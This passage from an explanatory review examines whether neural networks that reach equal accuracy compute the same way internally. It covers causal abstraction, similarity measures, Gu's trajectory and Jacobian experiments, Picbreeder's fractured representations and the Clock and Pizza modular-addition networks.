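All these measures leave out what the later layers do with a hidden state. If two networks both have the hidden state (x_1, x_2), but one outputs the sum and the other the difference, every measure in the table gives a perfect match. To account for the later layers, we can change part of the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They replace part of the hidden state for the base with the corresponding part for the source, then let the network finish. They make the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

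Researchers usually look for the relevant part of the hidden state by training an alignment map, an invertible function that puts the hidden state into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then map the result back. So they again have to decide which changes of coordinates to allow.

A map that can only rotate the hidden state can miss an algorithm that the network implements. For example, an algorithm might compute x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, then use them to recover x_1 and x_2. In Network 1, rotating the hidden state by 45° gives one coordinate proportional to the sum and another proportional to the difference, and we can swap either one separately. In Network 2, changing the sum while keeping the difference fixed means moving the hidden state in the direction (10, 0.1). But the coordinate in that direction is proportional to 100x_1 + 0.01x_2 rather than to the sum,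 so no rotation works, even though Network 2 is only a recoding of Network 1.

Allowing every invertible map removes this problem, because we can then combine the recoding with the alignment map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how an abstraction carries over to a recoded network this way. It also notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

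Allowing every map also makes the test too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, and that every layer has at least one hidden state leading to each possible answer. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, sending each combination of values created by a swap to some hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer.

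The researchers also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names, then picks one. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

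The score was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. This suggests that the map had memorised details of the names, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches. But the nonlinear maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled rule for how flexible a map should be.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on the output.

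Suppose the first hidden number determines the verb, with a negative value for "is" and a positive value for "are", and the second is the idle neuron's value. The state is (−0.5, −1) for "the man" and (−0.5, 1) for "the woman". If we replace the component of the man's state along the direction (1, 1) with the woman's, his state becomes (0.5, 0) and the verb becomes "are". The verb changes only because this direction mixes the unused number with the used one, but the change could be mistaken for evidence that gender controls the verb.

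The researchers found the same effect in Pythia-1b, a real language model, without adding a neuron and using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves two-digit additions with 99.1% accuracy. Swapping the variable they found could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, which is what the algorithm predicts without the carry. Yet deleting the two directions involved reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them for addition. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

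As a further check, they suggest comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two were perpendicular for the false gender rule and for the carry variable, but could line up for genuine agreement in number between subjects and verbs.

### Usable information and equivalent interpretations

Some newer definitions of similarity include a choice of which differences to ignore. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define similarity in terms of what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, could extract from a hidden layer. Two layers are representationally similar if maps from that family can reconstruct each layer from the other. They are functionally similar if both contain the same information about the task in a form the family can use.

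Stitching is a practical test of functional similarity. We run an input through the early layers of one network, apply a trained connecting map, and feed the result into the later layers of the other. The score is the combined network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the later layers. Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions and take the lower score. They also take the lower score for reconstruction, which would correct the misleading match between Networks C and A, because A's hidden number explains only half the variance in C's hidden state.

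Allowing a more flexible family of maps provably never lowers the reconstruction score. Two layers can therefore look different when we allow only rotations and identical when we allow any linear map. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, almost every pair with very high representational similarity also had high functional similarity, but many pairs with high functional similarity were not representationally similar. For fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91) closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations with uniform scaling.

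This framework makes the choice explicit but leaves it to the user. Stitching also relies on accuracy, which measures only the final output. A good score shows that a layer in one network carries enough information for the other network to finish the task, but the two networks may have obtained that information differently. The experiments did not include transformers.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare networks' algorithms without first describing them. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it performs the task. They then use a distance based on linear maps to check whether each network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variants than to those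 of the other network. The "congruity" score is 1 if a network's own variants are closer in exactly half of the comparisons, and it falls to 0 if they are closer in all or none of them.

This method's advantage is its baseline, a measurement of how much hidden states vary when the algorithm stays the same. Sun and Toneva tested it on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

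They also applied the method to the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them.

These results are the most direct evidence here that comparing hidden states can distinguish networks that use different algorithms but have nearly equal accuracy. But the method doesn't detect differences that a linear map can remove, and it requires knowing something about which parts of a network matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took that knowledge from the earlier studies. Some pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, also looked more alike than those studies suggest, and the researchers don't know why.

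## How far did hidden trajectories and layer Jacobians differ at equal accuracy?

Gu trained two networks of the same design that both labelled 99.75% of test inputs correctly, but one network's hidden trajectories were almost 60 times as far from a known correct path as the other's. A network could therefore label inputs accurately without following the correct path. It is less clear how much the two networks differed, because Gu measured the distances in raw coordinates, and only one network could be expected to use the same coordinates as the correct path.

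Gu calls the combination of a network's hidden trajectories and layer Jacobians its "propagation field". Gu treats depth as time, so an input moves through the hidden states like a particle in a current.

### A task with a known correct path

In an ordinary task, nobody knows what the hidden states should be. Gu got around this by inventing a hidden point z that moves according to a known differential equation, the "teacher":

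dz/dt = f*(z, t)

The equation combines rotation, contraction and a nonlinear term. Solving it from a random starting position z(0) gives a point's path up to a final time T. The network's input x is a fixed function of z(0). In task A, the label depends only on where the point is at time T, such as which side of a line it is on. In task B, the label depends on the route, such as the direction in which the point winds.

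Gu compared three models. One was an ordinary network that maps x directly to a label. The other two were flow models, which learn an equation of their own, dẑ/dt = f_θ(ẑ, t), and follow it step by step before choosing a label. One flow model learned from labels alone. The other minimised

L_task + α Σ‖ẑ(t_k) − z(t_k)‖² + β Σ‖f_θ(ẑ(t_k), t_k) − f*(z(t_k), t_k)‖² + γ L_solver

The second term penalises distance from the teacher's path at times t_k, and the third penalises differences in velocity. The last term penalises results that depend on the step size or numerical method used to solve the model's equation.

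| Task | What the flow model learned from | Accuracy | Path length | Trajectory error | Derivative error | Distance between Jacobian spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Labels | 0.9975 | 6.57 | 3.52 | 2.76 | 0.251 |
| A | Labels, path and derivatives | 0.9975 | 1.66 | 0.059 | 0.150 | 0.041 |
| B | Labels | 0.9900 | 4.09 | 3.33 | 1.89 | 0.217 |
| B | Labels, path and derivatives | 0.9900 | 1.66 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.033 |

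The last column gives the Wasserstein distance between distributions of the factors by which Jacobians stretch small changes. This distance is the smallest average shift in values that would turn one distribution into the other. In Gu's tests on ordinary networks, it compares neighbouring layers of the same network. If it does so here too, a low value means that the steps change smoothly from layer to layer, not that they resemble the teacher's.

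The abstract of Gu's paper describes the internal differences between endpoint-equivalent models as "orders of magnitude". In task A, the trajectory error differs by a factor of 60 and the derivative error by a factor of 18, but the Jacobian distance by a factor of only 6. The models match on accuracy but not on loss.

A more important limit is that one model was trained on the same quantities Gu used to score it. The comparison shows that networks can fit the same labels with very different trajectories, but not how much two networks would differ if both learned from labels in the usual way.

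The labels in task B depend on the route, but they barely reduced the label-only model's trajectory error, which was 3.33 compared with 3.52 in task A. This is probably because the starting position determines the whole route, so a network can compute the label from the input without following the route. The ordinary network did so with an accuracy of 0.9937, slightly better than either flow model.

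### How much of the gap is relabelling?

Suppose the teacher moves a point around a circle of radius 1:

dz_1/dt = −z_2  
dz_2/dt = z_1

A flow model could track exactly the same motion but store it as ẑ = (10z_1, 0.1z_2). Its equation would then be

dẑ_1/dt = −100ẑ_2  
dẑ_2/dt = 0.01ẑ_1

This is the same reversible recoding that relates Networks 1 and 2, so the model can still compute any label that the teacher's state determines. Yet the root-mean-square distance between the two paths is 6.4, larger than any trajectory error in Gu's table, and the Jacobian's stretching factors are 100 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 1.

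Gu's label-only model was free to do something similar, since its loss didn't depend on the teacher's coordinates, and the size of its error suggests that it may have. If the table gives lengths and errors in the same units, the error of 3.52 is about twice the length of the other model's entire path, which suggests that the label-only model's states were on a different scale or in a different part of the space. But the model may also have taken a different route, since it only has to finish on the correct side of a boundary to get the label right in task A.

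To separate these possibilities, one could fit an affine map (a linear recoding plus a shift) from the teacher's states to the model's on some of the trajectories, then measure its error on the rest. If the map explained nearly all the variance in those held-out trajectories, most of the gap would be a difference in coordinates. A large error would mean that the model's states evolved differently or that the model used a nonlinear recoding. The velocities should be compared using the same map, since ẑ = Az + b implies that the model's velocity is A times the teacher's.

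Researchers who infer equations of motion from brain recordings already use this control. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated recordings whose true equations are known. Its "State R²" is the share of the variance in a model's states that an affine function of the true states can explain. Fitting the map from true states to model states penalises models with extra states that the real system lacks. This matters because such models often reproduce the recorded activity better than models without extra states.

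*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) allows fewer changes. It reorders, rescales and shifts individual coordinates before scoring a model, because the paper proves that its method determines the states up to exactly those changes. *world2vec* (2026) fits an affine map and then rewrites the learned equation in the true coordinates. Across 71 simulated systems, its neural-network version had a median R² of about 0.8 without random disturbances and 0.98 with strong ones. Those models learned from series of observations, which contain far more information than labels, so we can't infer from this result how Gu's label-only model would score.

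A simpler check, which ignores any linear recoding, is to compare the Jacobians' eigenvalues at matching states. A flow model uses the same coordinates at every step, so a linear recoding changes each Jacobian J to QJQ⁻¹, with the same Q throughout. This can change the stretching factors but not the eigenvalues, which describe how fast small deviations grow, shrink or rotate. In the circle example, both versions have eigenvalues i and −i, which correspond to steady rotation at one radian per unit of time.

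Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, go further and allow smooth nonlinear recodings. They train an invertible map φ between the states of two models. If the first model has velocity f(x) at a state x, its velocity in the second model's coordinates is

(∂φ/∂x) f(x)

and the training makes this point in the same direction as the second model's velocity at φ(x). The score is the average cosine of the angle between them. By default it ignores differences in speed.

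Allowing any smooth recoding can make the comparison too lenient. Away from points where the motion stops, such a recoding can straighten any steady flow into parallel lines, at least within a small region, so any two such flows would match there. The comparison is informative when the region includes a feature that no smooth recoding can remove, such as a resting point or a closed loop. The affine test would be a better starting point for Gu's experiment.

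### Networks without a teacher

Gu also measured ordinary networks that learned only from labels. Three residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous hidden state, all reached 100% accuracy. Their path length rose from 1.19 with four layers to 1.47 with twelve, and their measured curvature rose from 0.048 to 0.218. A residual network and a transformer that both reached 100% accuracy had path lengths of 1.28 and 1.34 and almost the same curvature. These differences are much smaller than the sixty-fold gap in the teacher experiment, but two trajectories can have the same length and curvature and still go in different directions.

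As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Gu's experiments or a reply to them. The closest independent test is an earlier paper, Qian and Pehlevan's *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, so its hidden trajectory unfolds over time. Qian and Pehlevan compared networks by linear regression, which ignores most of the relabelling that Gu's distances count as differences.

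Forty standard networks were trained on each task, using ten random seeds at each of four scales for the starting weights. In one task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue, and kept a running total of the signal that the cue selected. The 40 networks' activities were almost perfectly predictable from one another. Raw distances between these activities would probably still have been large, because such distances also depend on the order of the neurons.

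Qian and Pehlevan then searched for alternatives by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ × (share of the reference network's activity that the new network's activity can linearly predict)

They left out the activity that directly drives the output, because any two networks that do the task well must share it. The direction of prediction also matters, because if they had penalised how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network could have kept the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

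In another task, networks had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was up or down. Standard networks store the answer in eight stable resting states, one for each combination. The first alternative network in the researchers' example had no stable resting state for any combination and relied on oscillations instead. In the running-total task, the eigenvalues of the Jacobians also differed, in a way no linear relabelling could produce. Only the standard network had resting points with a direction in which activity neither grows nor fades, which is how it holds a total.

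The scores were close but not equal. Standard networks usually did better under the conditions they were trained on, while some alternatives did better with heavy noise. Networks could therefore have very different trajectories and Jacobians with only slightly worse performance, but ordinary training on these tasks did not produce them. It does produce different solutions on some other tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss learned structurally different mechanisms, depending on their starting weights. That loss allowed any rhythm within a band of frequencies, so the networks' outputs could differ too.

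### Predicting a physical system

In other experiments, Gu trained networks to predict how a physical quantity, such as the concentration of dye in moving water, changes over time. The correct answers came from partial differential equations (PDEs). PDE-A describes simple drifting and spreading, PDE-B adds a nonlinear reaction, and PDE-C has coefficients that change over time or space.

The endpoint map predicts the state at one fixed time, the training horizon. The time-conditioned map also takes the desired time as input. The generator learns a rule for one small step and applies it repeatedly. The structured model does the same, but its rule has part of the form of a PDE built in. The table gives mean squared errors.

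| Model | PDE-A, training horizon | PDE-A, T = 2 | PDE-B, T = 2 | PDE-C, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint map | 0.0025 | 1.217 | 0.406 | 0.502 |
| Time-conditioned map | 0.251 | 1.394 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| Generator | 0.822 | 1.933 | 0.785 | 0.927 |
| Structured model | 0.175 | 0.195 | 0.099 | 0.092 |

Gu concludes that a model can fit the training horizon without learning how the system evolves. The endpoint map could not have learned this because it has no input for time, so at T = 2 it can presumably only repeat its answer for the training horizon. The models were also far from equally accurate at the training horizon, where the structured model's error on PDE-A was 69 times the endpoint map's.

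The generator learned a step-by-step rule, as Gu recommends, but it had the largest error at T = 2 on all three systems. The structured model's advantage therefore seems to come from the knowledge of physics that Gu built into it.

Anyone choosing a model by Gu's internal measures would have picked the wrong one, the generator. Halving the step size changed the generator's results less than the structured model's on every system (0.0018 against 0.0217 on PDE-A), and the generator was slightly better at predicting how a small change to the starting state spreads. So a model can be self-consistent and predict the effects of small changes well while its predicted states are badly wrong.

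One of Gu's controls raises a further doubt. On PDE-B, Gu trained a generator on randomly paired states, which should have left it no law to learn. Yet its error was 0.171, about half the 0.321 of the generator trained on the real sequences. Perhaps the generator trained on random pairs learned to predict an average state, and that average was more accurate than the other generator's forecasts.

### Training the interior directly

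If matching outputs does not fix a network's internal computation, developers could include that computation in the training objective. Gu tried this with images, text and speech that the network received in pieces. An image might arrive row by row, in a spiral, or from the centre outwards. Since the label does not depend on the order, a good network should make the same prediction each time. Gu calls the average difference between the network's outputs for different orders "path sensitivity".

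The table compares training on labels alone with training on the full objective, which penalises path sensitivity, dependence on the numerical method and abrupt changes in the Jacobian from layer to layer.

| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, full objective | Path sensitivity, labels only | Path sensitivity, full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.753 | 0.189 | 8.44 | 10.46 |
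| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.0405 | 0.0093 | 15.19 | 3.04 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.097 | 0.118 | 4.49 | 1.27 |
| AG News articles | 0.364 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.579 | 0.557 | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Spoken commands | 0.193 | 0.112 | 0.238 | 0.068 |

Accuracy rose only on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network also did better on orders it had not seen in training (0.109 against 0.085) and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-100, path sensitivity fell by four fifths, but accuracy fell to just below the 0.01 expected from random guessing. Gu warns that a network that gives the same answer to every input has no path sensitivity. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely on CIFAR-100, because a network that is 1% confident and right 1% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

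The accuracies are low even where the method helped. *IDER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 71% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet for a network trained on all the classes together. That network received whole images, so its task was easier than Gu's. Still, the improvement from 10% to 12% was measured on networks that had learned little of the task, and it may not carry over to better ones.

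Penalising path sensitivity alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.041 to 0.056 and lowered it on the other five datasets. In a separate comparison of objectives, the same kind of penalty raised accuracy from 0.347 to 0.846, so its effect appears to depend heavily on the set-up.

Gu returned to the teacher equation and varied how strongly the label depended on the path, to test when training on the path helps. This training reduced the trajectory error at all four settings. Accuracy on familiar inputs rose at only one, by 1.5 percentage points, and fell by 53 points when the label depended only on the endpoint. Accuracy on altered inputs rose at two settings, by 21 and 7.5 points.

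During training, a step that improves the fit to the labels may push the trajectory away from the teacher's. Gu compared several ways of balancing the two goals, and designed one to remove the part of each label-driven step that harms the trajectory match. That method was the most accurate, reaching an accuracy of 0.670 compared with 0.590 for standard training, but its trajectory error was higher, at 1.305 against 1.053.

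### Hidden states and forgetting

A network that learns tasks in sequence tends to forget the earlier ones. To test whether the hidden layers change along with this forgetting, Gu divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five labels each and trained a network on them one after another. After each task, Gu measured how far the hidden trajectories and Jacobians for images from earlier tasks had drifted.

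Trajectory drift correlated with loss of accuracy at 0.17, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation. The correlation for Jacobian drift was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gu reports a p-value of 0.016 for trajectory drift, which is consistent with a sample of 190 pairs, one for each combination of an earlier and a later task. These pairs overlap and seem to come from a single training sequence, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

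Gu then tried to prevent the drift by penalising changes in the hidden trajectories of stored examples. Trajectory drift fell from 5.73 to 0.56 and Jacobian drift from 0.119 to 0.033, but the final average accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 3.8% for no protection. DER++, an established method that replays stored images with their labels and the network's old scores, reached 13.5% with more drift on both measures. In a later set of runs, whose settings may have differed, penalising only the trajectories gave a trajectory drift of 13.6, about 24 times the earlier 0.56, but the accuracy was again 3.7%.

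Adding the penalties to DER++ gave more promising results. With 200 stored examples per task, it raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and reduced forgetting. With 100 examples, accuracy rose by 0.1 points, and with 50 it fell by 0.2, although drift decreased in both cases. Adding a version of the penalties to a simpler replay method lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

A gain of 1.1 points could be chance. In *What Must Replay Preserve?* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of DER++ on a ten-task version of CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points across random seeds. Those networks averaged 37.6% with 500 stored examples in total, whereas Gu's reached 13.1% with 200 for each of 20 tasks. Gu's version has twice as many tasks, and the network may have trained for less time. *DLER* (2026) reports 10.5% to 17.2% for DER++ in online learning, where data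 arrive as a stream and the network usually sees each example once. Gu's baseline is therefore not unusually low for this kind of training.

Gu's penalty also discourages any change to the raw hidden states, including harmless recodings. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) had already proposed the looser requirement that a learned linear map be able to recover the old hidden features from the new ones. The network can then rearrange its features and represent new classes in directions that the old tasks did not use. Repeating Gu's drift measurements after fitting such a map would test whether forgetting correlates more strongly with information loss than with movement in raw coordinates.

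## Do networks trained in practice compute the same thing in the same way?

Networks that learn the same task usually share some internal structure. How much they share depends on the task, the training method and how finely one describes the computation. The most direct evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to examine every hidden neuron. For large models, researchers mostly rely on similarity scores and disagree about how to interpret them.

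### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw a picture one pixel at a time. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that records the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display those values as a picture too.

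Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the site randomly altered the networks that produced those favourites to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over the generations. Visitors didn't have to have a goal in mind, but some lines of descent led to pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

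Kumar and colleagues rewrote these three networks in ordinary layers without changing what they computed. They then trained networks with the same layered designs from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce each picture. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals. This is a closer match than equal accuracy, because it covers the colour of every pixel.

The hidden neurons of the evolved skull network and its trained copy do not match. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, 12 layers show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output.

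Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make the skull wink, or swing the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers selected the examples they printed but also published the full set.

They call the trained copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms. "Entangled" means features that should vary independently change together. In the trained apple network, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

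Two formulas for the same function illustrate the idea of fracture:

y = k[ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]  
y = k_1ReLU(x) + k_2ReLU(−x)

Both give |x| when k, k_1 and k_2 are all 1, but changing one weight in each leads to different functions. In the first, k sets the slope on both sides of zero, so changing it preserves the symmetry. In the second, each side has its own weight, so changing only one breaks the symmetry.

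The trained skull network might be just as orderly in other coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues looked for a better set with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The resulting pictures were slightly more organised, but still much less organised than those from the evolved network. They also shifted weights in random directions instead of one at a time, and the evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways while the trained one still became distorted. A random direction mixes many features, so this test could miss order that exists only along a few special directions, but it does make it unlikely that a simple rotation explains the difference between the networks.

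The comparison is also limited to three pictures, and the researchers judged the organisation of the networks mostly by eye. Picbreeder's visitors chose among randomly altered networks, which favours networks that produce good-looking pictures when altered. The weight tests therefore measure something close to what the breeding process selected for.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target contributes more to fracture than gradient descent does, and they do not claim that gradient descent always produces it. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later generations could build on it. They also cite a 2011 experiment that used evolution to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which may be a sign of fracture.

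Later studies found networks between the two extremes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which generated an image of a skull, altered the image fairly smoothly, but the changes did not correspond to separate features such as the mouth or eyes.

Gradient descent can also produce some of this order if something besides the target restricts the network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised most of its weights and trained it again. Many of its hidden neurons became symmetric. They got a similar result by starting with a dense network and repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, which reduced it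 from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods did not produce comparable order at the same size.

Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed between pictures. However, a weight with almost no effect on the picture would also pass, so a high score can reflect insensitivity to weight changes as well as good organisation.

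Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden states, and penalised the first network when its states were hard to compress. A network trained with this penalty to draw the butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained without it, but its hidden neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The loss on the picture allowed both internal representations, and the penalty favoured the more symmetric one.

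In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who both also worked on the original paper, tested whether the difference has consequences. They trained each picture network further on one region of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards an altered version and then back to the original. After up to 30 of these cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

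The evolved networks suffered the least damage of any on four alterations that suited them, such as opening the mouth. Every network deteriorated badly on a fifth, an X painted across one side of the skull. Most of the suitable alterations came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which could have made the test unfair, so Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model draw two new targets, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network again held up better over many cycles, although other targets they tried worked less well.

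The evolved networks also differ from the trained ones in size and in the functions their neurons apply. To separate these differences from how the hidden layers are organised, the researchers trained standard networks to treat pixels as similar when the evolved network did. This reduced the damage in three of the four suitable tasks. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased the damage.

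These results seem to depend more on entanglement than on fracture. If training can change only the k's in the two formulas for |x|, neither network forgets anything when we train it on positive x alone, first towards a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1. The unified network's left side changes and then recovers. The fractured network's left side never changes, because ReLU(−x) is zero for every training example. The left side is damaged only if some weights affect both sides in an uncoordinated way.

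### Does the same problem affect large models?

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are also fractured and entangled, and that this limits their ability to generalise, learn and create. Much of their evidence comes from the models' outputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

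Such failures are weak evidence of fracture. GPT-3 might have used separate mechanisms for adding stationery and animals, or it might have used one mechanism and passed it the wrong numbers for the animals. GPT-4 gets the animal question right, but that doesn't rule out fracture, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a network can be fractured inside and still output a perfect image of a skull.

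Studies of models' internals are more informative, but their findings are mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello that tracked the state of the board with many narrow rules, each suited to particular positions. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A central part of the mechanism is therefore unified, at least for addition in that model.

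### The Clock and the Pizza

The skull networks came from two very different training methods. To see how much variety ordinary training produces, researchers have studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do addition that wraps around at 59.

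The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle, or around several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to compute the sum from there. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, adds the two angles. If a has the angle u and b has the angle v, the result is the point

(cos(u + v), sin(u + v)).

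Computing this point requires multiplication, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. A transformer's attention component can multiply.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

cos((u − v)/2) × (cos((u + v)/2), sin((u + v)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so later layers can find the sum from the midpoint's line. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. The table shows both methods on a 12-hour clock, with 12 at 0° and each hour adding 30°.

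| Sum | Clock: angle of the result | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 30° | 195° (the same line) | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks reduced this problem by combining several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

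Zhong and colleagues concluded that a standard transformer used the Clock algorithm and a version with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm. Part of their evidence was the score each network gave the correct answer. This score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in the Pizza network, as expected from the midpoint's distance from the centre, and much less in the Clock network. So although both networks had learned to add, they did not compute the same function, and we could tell them apart by their output scores without looking inside.

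The researchers also compared the derivatives of the output with respect to each input's position. A small change in either position has the same effect on the midpoint, so in a Pizza network the two derivatives should match. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network.

### The same models, examined again

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded one Clock model and one Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined neurons in groups, putting together those that used the same circle. Just before the ReLU, the value of each neuron in the first layer after attention was approximately

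cos(u + φ) + cos(v + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that belong to that neuron. If the two phases are equal, the formula becomes

(cos u + cos v) cos φ − (sin u + sin v) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two numbers, cos u + cos v and sin u + sin v. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, so the input pairs fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group's neurons depend on all four numbers, cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v, and the input pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A pure Clock would produce a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would map to the same point.

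Both models produced a disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network without attention that received the two inputs side by side instead of adding them. It produced a torus, with four components that each explained about a quarter of the variance. Hundreds of further training runs gave similar results. They concluded that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, and that the pure Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

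The shared disc is good evidence against a pure Clock in that layer, but it doesn't show that the two designs are the same throughout. When the researchers repeated Zhong and colleagues' derivative test on many networks, the results for standard and constant attention differed by 0.78 on a statistical measure of distance between distributions. They label this a very strong difference in their table, but in the text they describe the two designs as very close on every measure. They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers had an extra term that depended directly on a + b, as a Clock would require.

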